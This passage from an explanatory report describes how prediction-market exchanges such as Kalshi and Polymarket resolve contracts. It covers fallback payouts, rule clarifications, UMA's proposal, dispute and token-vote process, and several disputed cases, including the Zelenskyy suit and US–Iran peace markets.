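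When the fallbacks fail to settle a contract, the exchange can split the money between the two sides. Under rule changes that Kalshi filed with the CFTC in November 2024, it decides a "fair payout allocation" when missing data or some other contingency makes the outcome impossible to determine. Polymarket has a 50–50 outcome that pays each side 50 cents a share, so a trader who bought Yes at 62 cents loses 12 cents a share and one who bought at 20 cents gains 30. Only 0.4% of the contracts in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample ended in a split, a void or some other unusual settlement.

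### Clarifications issued after trading begins

No one can foresee every outcome when writing a market's rules, so exchanges add to them during trading. Polymarket calls these additions "Additional context", and under its documentation they can explain a question but not change its fundamental intent. According to the community's Polymarket Guide, Polymarket issues them before an event that traders expect to be ambiguous, after an event that traders interpret differently, or during a dispute.

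Polymarket determines outcomes through UMA, an oracle, which is a mechanism for bringing information about outside events to a blockchain-based market. Someone proposes an answer, and if others keep objecting, holders of UMA's token vote. UMA's *What are Prediction Market Clarifications?* (2025) defends clarifying a market's rules with the example of a candidate who drops out of a race when the rules never mentioned that possibility. UMA argues that without a clarification, people would exploit the gap for profit.

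The same post gives the example of Polymarket's contract on whether TikTok would be banned in 2025. In January 2025 someone proposed an outcome and someone else disputed it. Polymarket then issued a clarification saying that the contract should resolve Yes because a law banning TikTok, which the Supreme Court had upheld, had taken effect. Polymarket was telling the voters the answer rather than just defining a term. UMA insists that its voters keep the final say, but it also reports that they had never voted against a clarification. Even if every clarification was correct, a trader in a disputed market had good reason to treat Polymarket's note as the decision.

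*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) uses blockchain records up to late 2025 to reconstruct the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions, including the text of their rules at each moment. The questions' creators had issued 1,549 clarifications, which affected 1,350 questions, or 0.7% of the total.

To date the clarifications, Nechepurenko linked each one to the requests that Polymarket's software sends to UMA for an answer. A dispute can trigger a new request, so one clarification may have several links, and there were 1,711 links in all. In 1,426 of these (83%), the clarification came after the request was created and before anyone had proposed an answer. On Polymarket's newer systems, the software sends the request when the question is set up, and the first proposal typically takes between two and nine days, so most clarifications arrived while the market was still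 running normally. In about 13% of the links, the clarification came after a first proposal, including 51 where UMA had already settled the linked request.

Nechepurenko could not establish when the events happened. If a politician gives an ambiguous speech on Monday, Polymarket clarifies on Tuesday and someone proposes an answer on Wednesday, the clarification counts toward the 83%, even though it came after the speech. The data also can't show that clarifications cause disputes or price moves, because creators clarify questions that are already troublesome.

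Anyone can post a note to the blockchain bulletin board where clarifications appear, and 12 of the updates came from someone other than the question's creator. Only the creator's notes are authoritative, so a reader should check who posted a note and when. A price from before a clarification should be quoted with the old text, because traders had not yet seen the new wording.

Polymarket occasionally promises in advance not to update a contract's rules. The community's Polymarket Guide cites a contract on whether Joe Biden would be "senile" during a debate. Its rules ruled out updates, and Polymarket made none when a dispute arose. Traders then know that the rules won't change, but any gaps in them will remain.

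### Similar titles, different claims

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, searched 102,275 events from ten platforms, running from 2018 to August 2025, for the same event on different exchanges. "Non-fungible" here means that two contracts aren't interchangeable the way two dollar bills are. Software first picked out pairs with similar text, and then a language model compared their rules, cutoff times and sources to judge whether both contracts would pay in the same circumstances. A person labelled a sample of pairs as a check.

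About 6% of the events had a matching or logically related contract on another platform. Even among the most heavily traded matches, prices typically stayed 2–4% apart after costs. In ordinary finance, traders would close this gap by buying the cheaper version and selling the more expensive one. On prediction markets, they have to keep money on both exchanges until each contract resolves, because neither exchange recognises the other's contract.

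Gebele and Matthes list three ways rules with nearly identical wording differ: the source, the cutoff time, and the treatment of exceptions. Their example is the daily high temperature in New York. Kalshi takes it from the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket from the one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two stations often record different temperatures. Both rules are precise and name a reliable source, but the two markets can still pay opposite sides on a given day. The software and the human checker both marked the pair as the same.

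It was also the only such error the researchers found when they compared the rules and known outcomes of their matches. Most of the 2–4% gap therefore probably comes from the cost of tying up money, not from hidden differences in the rules. But checking past outcomes can't reveal differences that matter only in a crisis, such as a disputed election, if no such crisis occurred.

These differences sometimes move prices a long way. Monad, a blockchain company, compared two 2025 contracts on whether the United States would create a bitcoin reserve, priced at 51% on Polymarket and 37% on Kalshi. According to Monad's blog, Kalshi required confirmation from the *New York Times* or the White House, while Polymarket accepted an official page such as a Treasury FAQ. Monad attributes Kalshi's lower price to these stricter conditions. But Kalshi's rule was looser in another way. If the president had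 signed a reserve bill on 31 December and the government held no bitcoin under it until January, Kalshi would have paid Yes holders and Polymarket would have paid No holders. A trader who bought Yes on one and No on the other to profit from the price difference could have lost both bets.

Polymarket and Kalshi reached different results on whether the rapper Cardi B performed in the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. She danced on stage, but viewers couldn't tell whether she was singing. Polymarket resolved its contract to Yes, although someone then disputed that result. Kalshi's rules, as the law firm Steptoe notes, excluded people who danced or appeared without singing or playing an instrument, but they were unclear about a dancer who may have been singing. According to Fortune (2026), Kalshi settled at the last price before it paused trading, which was 26 cents for Yes and 74 for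 No. That payout reflects the traders' estimate, not a separate finding about whether she performed.

### The 2024 presidential contracts

Polymarket's main contract on the 2024 US presidential election was to resolve once the Associated Press, Fox News and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate, according to the rule quoted in UMA's *U.S. Presidential Election* (2024). If they had not agreed by inauguration day, 20 January 2025, it would resolve "based on who is inaugurated".

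Kalshi settles its presidential election contracts on the inauguration, not on news organizations' calls. Under its *PRES* terms, a candidate's contract pays if the candidate "or another <party> representative" is the first person inaugurated for the new term. The source is the Office of the President, and someone who takes office only as acting president does not count. Under its *PRESPERSON* terms, a contract pays only if the named person takes the oath, so it resolves to No if a successor from the same party is inaugurated instead. If a listed candidate dies, Kalshi pays out at the last price before the death, unless it decides that this price is unfair and refers the matter to a committee.

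Jack Such, Kalshi's head of market research, defended the wait, telling CoinDesk that candidates and media may disagree about who won but only one person will be inaugurated. Kalshi was also paying 4% interest on open positions, so traders lost little by waiting. Even without that interest, a 75-day wait would have cost them less than a cent on the dollar at 4% a year.

CoinDesk's *If U.S. Election Is Disputed, Prediction Markets Could Face 'Hornet's Nest'* quotes the lawyer Aaron Brogan, who saw the appeal of Polymarket's rule because it pays early when most people accept the result. But he expected "a big headache and a lot of litigation" if one of the three outlets reversed its call after the payout. News outlets have made wrong calls before, as the *Chicago Daily Tribune* did in 1948 when it announced Harry Truman's defeat.

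Flip Pidot, who had written about 5,000 contracts for PredictIt, called both rules "bad". He said Kalshi's was clear but settled on who takes office, whereas people thought they were betting on who wins. Polymarket's would also settle on who takes office if any one of the three outlets kept calling the race too close. In Pidot's example, Trump could win and then die, go to prison or decline to serve, so that Vance took the oath and every listed candidate's contract paid No. The example fits the person-only terms, except in the case of death. Under *PRES*, Trump's contract would pay Yes because Vance is another representative of his party. Pidot's objection is a good one, but his example depends on which of these two similar documents governs the trade.

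Pidot wanted the contract tied to the count of electoral votes in Congress on 6 January, when someone "certifiably wins". ForecastEx, another American exchange, had adopted nearly the same rule a week before the election. Its *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2024) defines the winner as the candidate whom Congress certifies, as published in the *Congressional Record*. ForecastEx would also delay the resolution while a lawsuit could still change the winner, so its traders might have had no fixed date for payment.

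Just before the vote, Polymarket opened a separate contract on who would be inaugurated. Lake (2024), in *Polymarket users who bet on the presidential election might not see payouts*, found that on the same day Trump was trading at 58% to win and 56% to be inaugurated. The longer wait for a payout explains only about half a cent of that two-cent gap. Some of the rest may reflect traders' fear that a declared winner would be kept out of office, but Harris's inauguration price, about 42%, was no lower than her price to win, so the gap is weak evidence of that fear.

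Gebele and Matthes found a wider gap between the exchanges. In the run-up to the vote, the price of Trump on Polymarket and on Kalshi differed by about 3 cents on average, and by as much as 7 for sustained periods. They treat Kalshi's contract as the stricter claim, reasoning that anyone inaugurated will have been called the winner, while a called winner might not be inaugurated. On that view, buying Yes for Trump on Polymarket and No on Kalshi always returns at least $1. They acknowledge in a footnote that both bets would have lost if the networks had called the race for Harris and Trump had then taken the oath.

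None of this was tested in 2024. Fox called the race first, the AP and NBC followed, and Polymarket resolved its $3.6 billion contract just before 11 a.m. Eastern time on the day after the election (CoinDesk, 2024). Polymarket kept the same rule for 2028, according to the copy in Struct's *Will Greg Abbott win the 2028 US Presidential Election?*.

### An invented race

Suppose Adams and Baker run for president and the result depends on one state. On day 1 all three news organisations call the race for Adams. On day 10 a recount puts Baker ahead, and they reverse their calls. On day 30 officials certify Baker. Adams has already sued, and on day 50 a court rules on the case. On day 75 someone takes the oath of office. This calendar is simpler than the American one, in which Congress counts the electoral votes about nine weeks after the election.

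The table gives the payout under two court rulings. In one, the court throws out the recount, officials certify Adams and she takes the oath. In the other, the court upholds the recount and Baker takes the oath.

| Rule | When it pays | Court sides with Adams | Court sides with Baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three news organisations agree (Polymarket, 2024) | Day 1 | Adams | Adams |
| First official certificate | Day 30 | Baker | Baker |
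| Certificate, but wait for lawsuits (as at ForecastEx) | After day 50 | Adams | Baker |
| First person to take the oath (Kalshi) | Day 76 or 77 | Adams | Baker |

The media rule pays Adams even if Baker becomes president. Polymarket's contract resolves about two hours after someone proposes the answer, if nobody objects, so by day 10 holders of Adams shares have probably collected their dollar. The rule that pays on the first certificate pays Baker even if Adams becomes president. Waiting for the courts avoids this mistake, provided that Adams sues in time. If she files on day 32, a rule like ForecastEx's may already have paid Baker.

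One newsroom's caution can reverse the payout. Suppose Fox holds back on day 1 while the other two call the race for Adams, and all three call it for Baker after the recount. Polymarket's rule then pays Baker on day 10, whatever the court decides later.

The oath rule gives the right result in both columns only because the court's winner and the new president are the same person. If Baker wins in court but declines to serve, and his running mate from the same party takes the oath, Kalshi's *PRES* terms pay Yes on Baker and its person-only terms pay No. If nobody takes the oath until the middle of February, Kalshi's contracts can stay open, because they expire as late as a year after the vote. A Polymarket contract written like its 2025 inauguration market would already have paid No on both candidates at the end of January. Polymarket's main contract falls back on whoever is inaugurated, and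 its rule doesn't cover an inauguration day when nobody is sworn in.

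## Who decides the outcome, and by what steps

After an event, somebody has to apply the contract's rules to it. On Kalshi, the exchange's staff do this. On Polymarket's international exchange, outsiders do it through UMA, by staking money on answers and, in a lasting dispute, by voting. Both procedures settle most contracts within hours and without a complaint, but they differ far more when the facts are unclear.

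### Kalshi decides for itself

Kalshi staff ordinarily wait for the contract's resolution source to publish a result, compare it with the rules, and declare an outcome. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* says this takes from one hour to more than twelve after trading closes, depending mainly on when the source's data arrives. Kalshi's *Market FAQs* says the "markets team" finalises results, usually about three hours after the outcome is known. Customers who have waited more than about twelve hours can contact the exchange through the chat in its app.

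Trading may continue while the team waits. Kalshi warns customers that the conditions for a payout may already have been met while a market is still open. It also won't revisit a settlement just because trading continued after the event seemed to be over.

Kalshi has an Outcome Review Committee for harder cases. Under the rulebook Kalshi filed in January 2025, parts of which it has since amended, the committee has three members. At least two must be public directors, meaning board members without significant business ties to the exchange. Kalshi posts a notice on its website that the outcome is under review, and the committee then has 24 hours to examine the evidence and decide. Two members can act for the whole committee if one of them is a public director, and members may not vote on matters in which they have an interest.

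Kalshi has "sole discretion" over whether to refer a case to the committee, and does so only before paying out. A trader can ask for a review but can't force one. A panel drawn from Kalshi's board appoints the committee's members, so the company ultimately chooses who checks its decisions.

### Paying when there is no clear answer

If Kalshi can't determine whether the contract's condition was met, it may pay both sides at the last traded price, as it did with the Super Bowl halftime contract. If there is no last traded price, or Kalshi considers it unfair, the committee decides how to divide the money.

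Individual contracts can have their own fallback rules, some of which produce an answer even when information is missing. Under Kalshi's terms for one contract on the level of an index, the affected contracts resolve No if data is missing or incomplete at the expiry time, so that No does not prove that the index missed its target. For a sports contract, Kalshi instead pays the last price it considers fair if the season is cancelled.

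Kalshi added a rule on deaths to its rulebook in March 2026, days after traders protested about its contract on Iran's supreme leader, according to Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. If the main subject of a contract dies before the contract expires, it pays the last price before the death. Prediction Desk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print* adds that Kalshi can use an earlier price if the circumstances leading to the death had already affected trading.

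Suppose a contract on a leader's departure trades at 20 cents, an airstrike hits his compound at 8 a.m., the price reaches 80 cents by noon, and state television announces his death at 1 p.m. The last price before the announcement is 80 cents, but Kalshi can settle the contract at 20. To choose between the two prices, the exchange must judge when traders should have started to expect a death. A later reader also couldn't tell from a 20-cent payout whether the leader left office.

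### Changing the terms after people have bought

Kalshi can also change a contract that people already hold. It can name a new resolution source if the original disappears or changes significantly, and it can move the expiry date if officials reschedule an event or publish data late.

Its emergency power is much wider. With the chief executive's approval, two managers can adopt a temporary rule without asking the CFTC first, although they must notify it within 24 hours. The rule can cancel a contract and return the money, shorten or extend the contract, or rewrite its terms. The rulebook's definition of an emergency includes fires and floods, but also "any circumstance that may materially affect the performance of the Contracts", which could cover almost anything.

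In October 2025 Kalshi used this power on election contracts that it had already certified to the CFTC. It said that trading could continue for several months after a winner was known, and that members expected to be paid sooner, without waiting for certification or a swearing-in. The complaint was reasonable, but a slow payout is hardly an emergency, and the change left buyers who had read the original terms holding contracts with different ones.

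The CFTC can suspend an exchange's emergency rule. On 12 July 2026 Kalshi filed an emergency rule that would have forcibly closed some existing trades involving residents of Michigan. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and directed Kalshi to honour the trades.

### What a customer can appeal

A trader who thinks that Kalshi's software mishandled an order can ask the exchange to check its electronic log. If she disagrees with the answer, she can appeal to a compliance officer, who must decide within ten days. The rulebook has no equivalent process for a trader who thinks that Kalshi resolved a contract wrongly, and the committee's decisions are final.

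Customers who dispute an outcome have no formal arbitration, independent appeal or outside ombudsman, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, although Kalshi's rulebook mentions arbitration and forbids anyone subject to it from ignoring an award. NexusFi describes a "Disputed" stage at which Kalshi reconsiders a contested result and may consult outside experts. If so, this is the exchange's practice rather than a rule, since the rulebook's chapters on settlement and outcome review include no such stage.

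Public complaints sometimes get a wrong resolution corrected, though traders with a small grievance or a small audience can't count on that. Next Event Horizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* describes contracts on football teams' win totals that Kalshi had resolved wrongly. After screenshots of the complaints drew more than a million views, Kalshi emailed customers that it had "determined" the contracts "in error" and paid the rightful winners the full $1.

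Betfair also decides outcomes itself, but its customers can take disputes to an independent service. British gambling licences require companies to offer this access, and Betfair already belonged to such a service in 2006. PredictIt's operator also decides outcomes. PredictIt and Kalshi settled their contracts differently after the same death in Iran because the terms differed. PredictIt's contract counted any way of vacating office, so it paid Yes, Breen reports, while Kalshi's contract paid the last price before the death.

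### Polymarket asks for proposals

Software, rather than a person, decides the outcome of Polymarket's "up or down" contracts, which ask whether an asset such as bitcoin will rise over a set period, often an hour. The software takes an average price at the start and another at the end from Chainlink, a service that supplies data to blockchains. The contract resolves Up if the second average is at least as high as the first, according to Polymarket's current documentation.

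For its other prediction markets, Polymarket uses UMA's Optimistic Oracle, which is called "optimistic" because it treats an answer as honest unless someone objects. When the outcome seems clear, a proposer submits an answer and a bond, a deposit they lose if the answer is wrong or too early. In late 2026 the bond is typically $750 in pUSD, a token that represents dollars. Others have two hours to object. If nobody does, the answer becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.

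Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* puts the reward at $2. A proposer who thinks his answer will stand with probability *q* expects to gain 2*q* dollars and to lose 750 × (1 − *q*) dollars of his $750 bond, so proposing is profitable only if *q* is above 750 ÷ 752, or about 99.7%. Someone who wants only the reward should therefore wait until there is practically no doubt. But an early Yes is worth $500 to a proposer who also holds 10,000 Yes contracts priced at 95 cents, and he may risk the bond to get it.

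The usual bond is $750, whether people have $10,000 or $10 million in a contract. The system relies on someone noticing a bad proposal within two hours and being willing to stake that amount to dispute it.

### Objection, reset and vote

An objector posts a bond equal to the proposer's. After the first objection, the system opens a new request and somebody proposes again, instead of the contract going straight to a vote, so a proposal made an hour too early doesn't delay payouts for days. If nobody objects to the second proposal within its own two-hour window, it becomes the outcome.

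UMA's voters still vote on the first proposal. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) explains that their vote settles only the abandoned round, and so decides who loses a bond. The contract follows the latest round, whatever the voters decide about the earlier one.

A second objection sends the contract to a vote. People first argue for 24 to 48 hours in UMA's channels on Discord, a chat service. The length varies because votes start every other day and, according to an older Polymarket page, discussion must last at least 24 hours. The vote then takes about 48 hours. Polymarket says the whole disputed process takes four to six days.

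UMA's voters are people who have staked its token by locking it in the voting system, and each person's vote is proportional to the number of tokens staked. Voters submit scrambled answers on the first day and reveal them on the second. This hides the running total during voting, so nobody can wait and copy the leading side, although voters can still read one another's arguments on Discord.

An answer wins only if UMA's token holders vote with enough tokens and a large enough share of those tokens goes to that answer. Otherwise the question rolls over to a later vote. The token holders can vote to change both thresholds.

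Voters who back the winning answer earn tokens, and those who back another answer, or don't vote, lose a small part of their stake. Voters are therefore rewarded for agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. In theory, a voter who can't see the other ballots will try to guess what most people will answer, and the truth is the easiest guess. This makes sense when the facts are clear. When a rule is ambiguous, a note from Polymarket is probably an easier guess than a voter's own reading, which may be why UMA's voters had never voted against one.

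The penalties also do little to encourage careful work. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that UMA's penalty for a missed vote is proportional to the voter's stake and doesn't depend on how hard the question is. A voter with 1,000 tokens staked risks the same amount on a football score as on the wording of a treaty, so she may decide that reading the treaty isn't worth the time.

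A proposer or voter can answer Yes, No, unknown or too early, according to 0xkowloon's *Market Resolution*. "Unknown" leads to the 50–50 payout and is final, although it may only show that the question had no clear answer. "Too early" pays nobody, and the system opens another request.

### Who may propose

Polymarket tells users that anyone can propose an outcome, but the software lets UMA restrict who can. Nechepurenko examined the newer version of UMA's oracle, which Polymarket used from August 2025. Each request can carry a list of approved proposers, and new requests inherit a default list unless an administrator changes it. UMA publishes criteria for joining the list. Nechepurenko found two updates to the default list in the blockchain records but couldn't determine which past requests had the restriction switched on. An approved list would restrict only proposals, and according to Polymarket's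 documentation, anyone can object to a proposed outcome.

Few people proposed outcomes, whatever the rule was. In November 2025 the newer version received 27,378 proposals from 89 blockchain addresses. One address made 45% of them, and the top five made 71%. Two months earlier a single address had made 66%. One company may control several addresses, so the real concentration could be higher. Objectors were more varied, with 39 addresses filing 64 disputes in November.

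Between September and November 2025, at least 99.7% of first proposals matched the final result. But the match is almost automatic, because a proposal that nobody challenges becomes the final result.

### What Polymarket's Protocol V2 changes

Polymarket's Protocol V2, its new set of contracts from autumn 2026, keeps the token vote. OpenZeppelin, a security company, audited the connecting software in July 2026 and found the same sequence as before of proposal, challenge, replacement after a first dispute, and vote.

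However, the new software gives more of the work to named organisations. UMA's automation now opens each request and chooses its bond and challenge period. An approved resolver has to settle the request before the result counts, and nothing on the blockchain limits how long that may take. If UMA's side gets stuck, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can resolve the contract. OpenZeppelin's review assumed that everyone with such a permission was honest and competent, so it doesn't show what would happen if one of them weren't.

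The new software also lets only an approved requester, such as Polymarket, add clarifications, and it keeps every version. Anyone could post on the old bulletin board.

### One contract through both procedures

Suppose both exchanges list the contract "Will the finance minister leave office by the end of the month?", with the government's website as the source. A trader holds 1,000 Yes contracts, bought at 70 cents each for a total of $700. At noon on Monday the minister resigns on television.

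If the website confirms the resignation at 3 p.m., Kalshi's markets team will probably declare Yes at about 6 p.m. The trader receives $1,000, a profit of $300. On Polymarket, someone proposes Yes at 3:10 p.m. If nobody has objected by 5:10 p.m., the answer is final. In Nechepurenko's data, the last technical step typically took one to ten minutes, so the trader has her $1,000 by about 5:20 p.m.

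Now suppose the website says the minister will stay until her successor arrives but gives no date. Kalshi can refer the question to its committee at 6 p.m. on Monday and must have a decision by 6 p.m. on Tuesday. On Polymarket, someone objects to the first proposal at 4 p.m. on Monday. Another proposal follows at 4:30 (in Nechepurenko's data, replacements typically arrived within 5 to 50 minutes). At 6 p.m. someone objects again, and the contract goes to the voters. Debate lasts 24 to 48 hours and voting another 48, so the answer should come between Thursday evening and Friday evening.

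| What happens | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody doubts the answer | Monday, about 6 p.m.: $1,000 | Monday, about 5:20 p.m.: $1,000 |
| The resignation is unclear, and the decider says Yes | By Tuesday, 6 p.m.: $1,000 | Thursday or Friday evening: $1,000 |
| The resignation is unclear, and the decider says No | By Tuesday, 6 p.m.: nothing | Thursday or Friday evening: nothing |
| The decider finds no clear answer | Last traded price: $800 if that was 80 cents | 50–50: $500 |

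In the bottom row, someone who bought at 70 cents makes $100 on Kalshi and loses $200 on Polymarket, although both exchanges reached the same conclusion about the minister.

The second path on Polymarket also requires $3,000 in bonds, $750 from each of two proposers and two objectors. The trader doesn't have to post any of it. Trading continues until the contract resolves, so she can also sell while she waits. The price at that point depends on how traders expect UMA's voters to read the rules.

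### How often people object

Nechepurenko counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes on Polymarket up to 30 November 2025, or about one dispute per hundred proposals. Of these disputes, 253 came in a later round, after an earlier request for the same question had been replaced. Fewer than one in five questions with a disputed first proposal can therefore have been disputed again, and only about one proposal in 630 was disputed in a later round. The median time from these later disputes to a settled answer ranged from 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the software version.

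The dispute rate was 1% overall, but it differed greatly between those versions. People disputed 2.6% of first proposals in a round on an older version, and 0.26%, or about one in 380, on the version in use from August 2025. The newer rate is close to the one contract in 320 that Mahrous and Di Pietro found in their larger sample. The newer version also had the lists of approved proposers, which may have kept careless ones out. But Polymarket was adding contracts quickly in that period, and a larger share of easy questions would also have lowered the rate, so the data can't separate the two effects.

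Most disputes are probably about timing rather than what happened. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer before the contract's specified resolution time. For example, a proposer who says No on 20 June to a ceasefire contract that runs until 30 June is wrong even if no ceasefire follows. A "disputed" label therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the facts are in doubt, and it helps to check the proposal's date against the deadline first.

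The size of the bond probably also keeps the dispute rate down. On a contract with $300 in it, a wrong answer could easily stand because nobody cares enough to stake $750 against it.

### Augur and Reality.eth

Two other oracles show that there are different ways to settle an argument between people with money at stake.

Augur, an exchange that opened on the Ethereum blockchain in 2018, also has its token holders decide outcomes. A reporter states an outcome, and others can dispute it by staking Augur's token on a different one. Each further round requires a larger stake. If the stakes become large enough, the system splits into parallel copies, one for each answer, and holders must choose which copy to move their tokens to. Tokens in a copy that nobody trusts should become worthless, so people who support a false answer should lose money.

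Liu and colleagues doubt that this protects traders well enough on either Augur or UMA. A liar's loss depends on how far the token's price falls, not on how much the liar gained. Someone with $50,000 in tokens loses $5,000 if a scandal lowers their price by 10%. If the false answer pays that person $100,000 on a contract, they still come out ahead. The fall in the token's price also does nothing to compensate the people who lost the $100,000.

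Reality.eth's first stage uses bonds instead of a vote. Anyone can answer a question by posting a bond, and anyone can replace that answer by posting at least double. The bonds in a dispute might rise from $100 to $200, $400 and $800. The last answer stands if nobody outbids it within a set period, and its supporters collect the losing bonds. Before the period ends, anyone can pay a fee to send the question to an arbitrator whom its creator chose at the start, and that ruling is final. The rising bonds make it expensive to defend an obviously false answer, because the prize for correcting it grows each round. But the side with less money can run out, so on a valuable contract the choice of arbitrator matters more than the bidding.

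### Whom each design trusts

Traders on Kalshi rely on its staff to read the source correctly and on its managers not to use their discretion for the company's benefit. An affiliate with the same parent company also trades on the exchange for profit. The rulebook requires the affiliate to keep separate systems and bars it from non-public information about settlement, but traders have to trust that this separation works. They do know which company made the decision, and a federal regulator can overrule some of Kalshi's actions, as the regulator did over the Michigan trades.

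Reality.eth ultimately relies on an arbitrator chosen by the question's creator, which may be a person, a company or another voting system. A contract that uses Reality.eth is as reliable as that arbitrator, so the arbitrator's identity is worth checking first.

Holders of UMA's token have the final say on Polymarket outcomes. If most of the staked tokens back a false answer, the rules treat it as correct, and Liu and colleagues note that there is no independent check on the vote. Some voters may also hold the contract they are judging. Under Protocol V2, traders must also trust the administrators of UMA and Polymarket, because they control who can propose a result and when it counts.

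Token holders seldom decide the outcome. About 99% of proposals in Nechepurenko's data met no objection. Someone who cites an ordinary Polymarket resolution as evidence is usually relying on one proposer, quite possibly one of the five busiest, and on nobody having put up $750 to challenge the answer within two hours.

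## When a resolution is disputed: cases, conflicts of interest and remedies

Traders dispute only about 1% of proposed outcomes on Polymarket, but a *Wall Street Journal* analysis published in May 2026 covered nearly 2,000 disputed contracts over a year, with roughly $5 billion at stake, according to Market Briefs, a financial newsletter. Holders of UMA's token ruled on 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier.

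Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. In 1,792 of them, voters answered "too early", which only postpones the decision. In the other 1,531, they answered Yes 823 times, No 640 times and "unknown" 68 times. About 96% of the final answers were therefore Yes or No, although some of these contracts had wording with two reasonable readings, or evidence that arrived after the deadline.

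The table lists four disputes that token holders decided. The sums are trading volumes, so the payouts were smaller.

| Contract | What Yes required | What had happened | Vote | Traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's minerals, 2025 | Ukraine agrees to a US deal before April | No agreement yet | Yes | About $7 million |
| Zelenskyy's suit, 2025 | He appears in public in a suit by 30 June | He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers | No | $242 million |
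| US–Iran peace, 2026 | A "permanent peace deal" by 15 June | Both governments announced a memorandum, with some 60-day terms | Yes | Over $120 million |
| Strategy's bitcoin, 2026 | The company sells any bitcoin by 31 May | It sold 32 and disclosed this on 1 June | No | Over $60 million |

### A vote against the evidence

In early 2025, as the Trump administration pressed Ukraine for a share of its mineral wealth, Polymarket listed a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a deal before April. In late March someone proposed resolving it to Yes, although no qualifying agreement existed and days remained to reach one. Someone else disputed the proposal, and the question went to UMA's voters, who accepted Yes when the correct answer at that point was "too early". The two governments signed a minerals agreement on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

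This is the clearest known case of a vote that contradicted public evidence, because nobody had to interpret a difficult word. Polymarket described the vote as an unprecedented governance attack by a "whale", a holder of a very large number of tokens. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* quotes the company's promise to build "systems, monitoring, and more" to prevent a repeat. The Yes outcome stood, though, so Polymarket's record of the contract is wrong about March 2025.

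One large holder can also sway voters who have no bet. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, points out that UMA rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, so voters who know the right answer may be afraid to choose it once large holders have visibly backed the wrong one. UMA hides ballots until the second day, but a large holder can still announce a position in the discussion beforehand.

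### Arguments about a word

A Polymarket contract would pay Yes holders if Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He had avoided formal clothes since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. At a NATO summit in June he wore a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. The contract first resolved to Yes on 1 July, but after nine days of disputes UMA's voters settled on No.

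Traders who had bought Yes pointed to the many news outlets that had called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit. People on the other side said it had no tie and that the jacket and trousers did not match. There was also a precedent for No, as UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the clothes met the technical definition, but most people wouldn't think of them as a suit. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, said there was "no evidence of manipulation", and The Defiant also found no proof of any. The May decision makes No easier to defend than the angriest traders admitted. But the resolution shows only how voters interpreted "suit", and a photograph is much better evidence of what Zelenskyy wore.

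More than 57% of the trading, about $138 million, took place in the last six days, when people already knew what Zelenskyy had worn. Buyers in that period were betting on the resolution vote, so a price from July doesn't measure the chance that he would wear a suit.

A year later, traders argued over the word "permanent". On 14 June 2026 the United States and Iran announced an agreement, and Polymarket had a series of contracts on whether they would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reported that total trading on these contracts had passed $345 million by the next day. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) attributed more than $120 million of this to the contract with the 15 June deadline. Struct (2026), a site that copies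 Polymarket's listings, gave $144 million for the same contract.

The rules required an agreement to "explicitly indicate" that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise to signal a lasting end to them, and they excluded temporary agreements. Trump's written statement that the deal was "now complete" supported Yes, as did confirmation from Iran's Supreme National Security Council that the two countries had finalised a memorandum of understanding. But the memorandum also gave No voters a case, because it included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear program and the sanctions for later talks. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) called it an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. On 17 June, while the vote was under way, Trump told reporters, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them."

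Yes became the final result with more than 99% of the voting power. Losing traders told Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, that the formal signing took place only on 17 June and that nobody had published a signed document by the deadline. According to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*, the two sides kept attacking each other afterward and clearly had not reached a final agreement to end the war.

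The later attacks are a weak objection, because the contract was about the terms of an agreement on 15 June, not whether the peace lasted. The objection about the signature is also weak, since the contract required the two countries to agree, and Polymarket opened a separate contract on whether they would "physically sign". The objection about the 60-day terms is much stronger, because the rules excluded temporary deals. Without a published text, voters had to rely on how officials described the memorandum, and officials had reasons to call it permanent. The 99% vote is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures tokens, most of which belong to a few holders, and UMA penalises anyone who votes with the minority.

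Polymarket settled a similar dispute about Venezuela by publishing a note. In January 2026 American forces seized the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York. Traders had put roughly $10 million into contracts on whether the United States would "invade" Venezuela, and many of them thought they had won. The rules required a military offensive intended to establish control over some part of the country. In its note, Polymarket said that a raid to capture Maduro did not qualify, and that Trump's remark that the United States would "run" Venezuela did not change this. The written definition supported No, but many people would call the raid an invasion, so citing only the contract's title and its No result could mislead readers about what happened.

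### A sale disclosed a day late

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a software company known for its huge bitcoin holdings. Polymarket listed a contract on whether it would sell any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 31 May 2026. On 1 June, the company reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million, its first sale since 2022.

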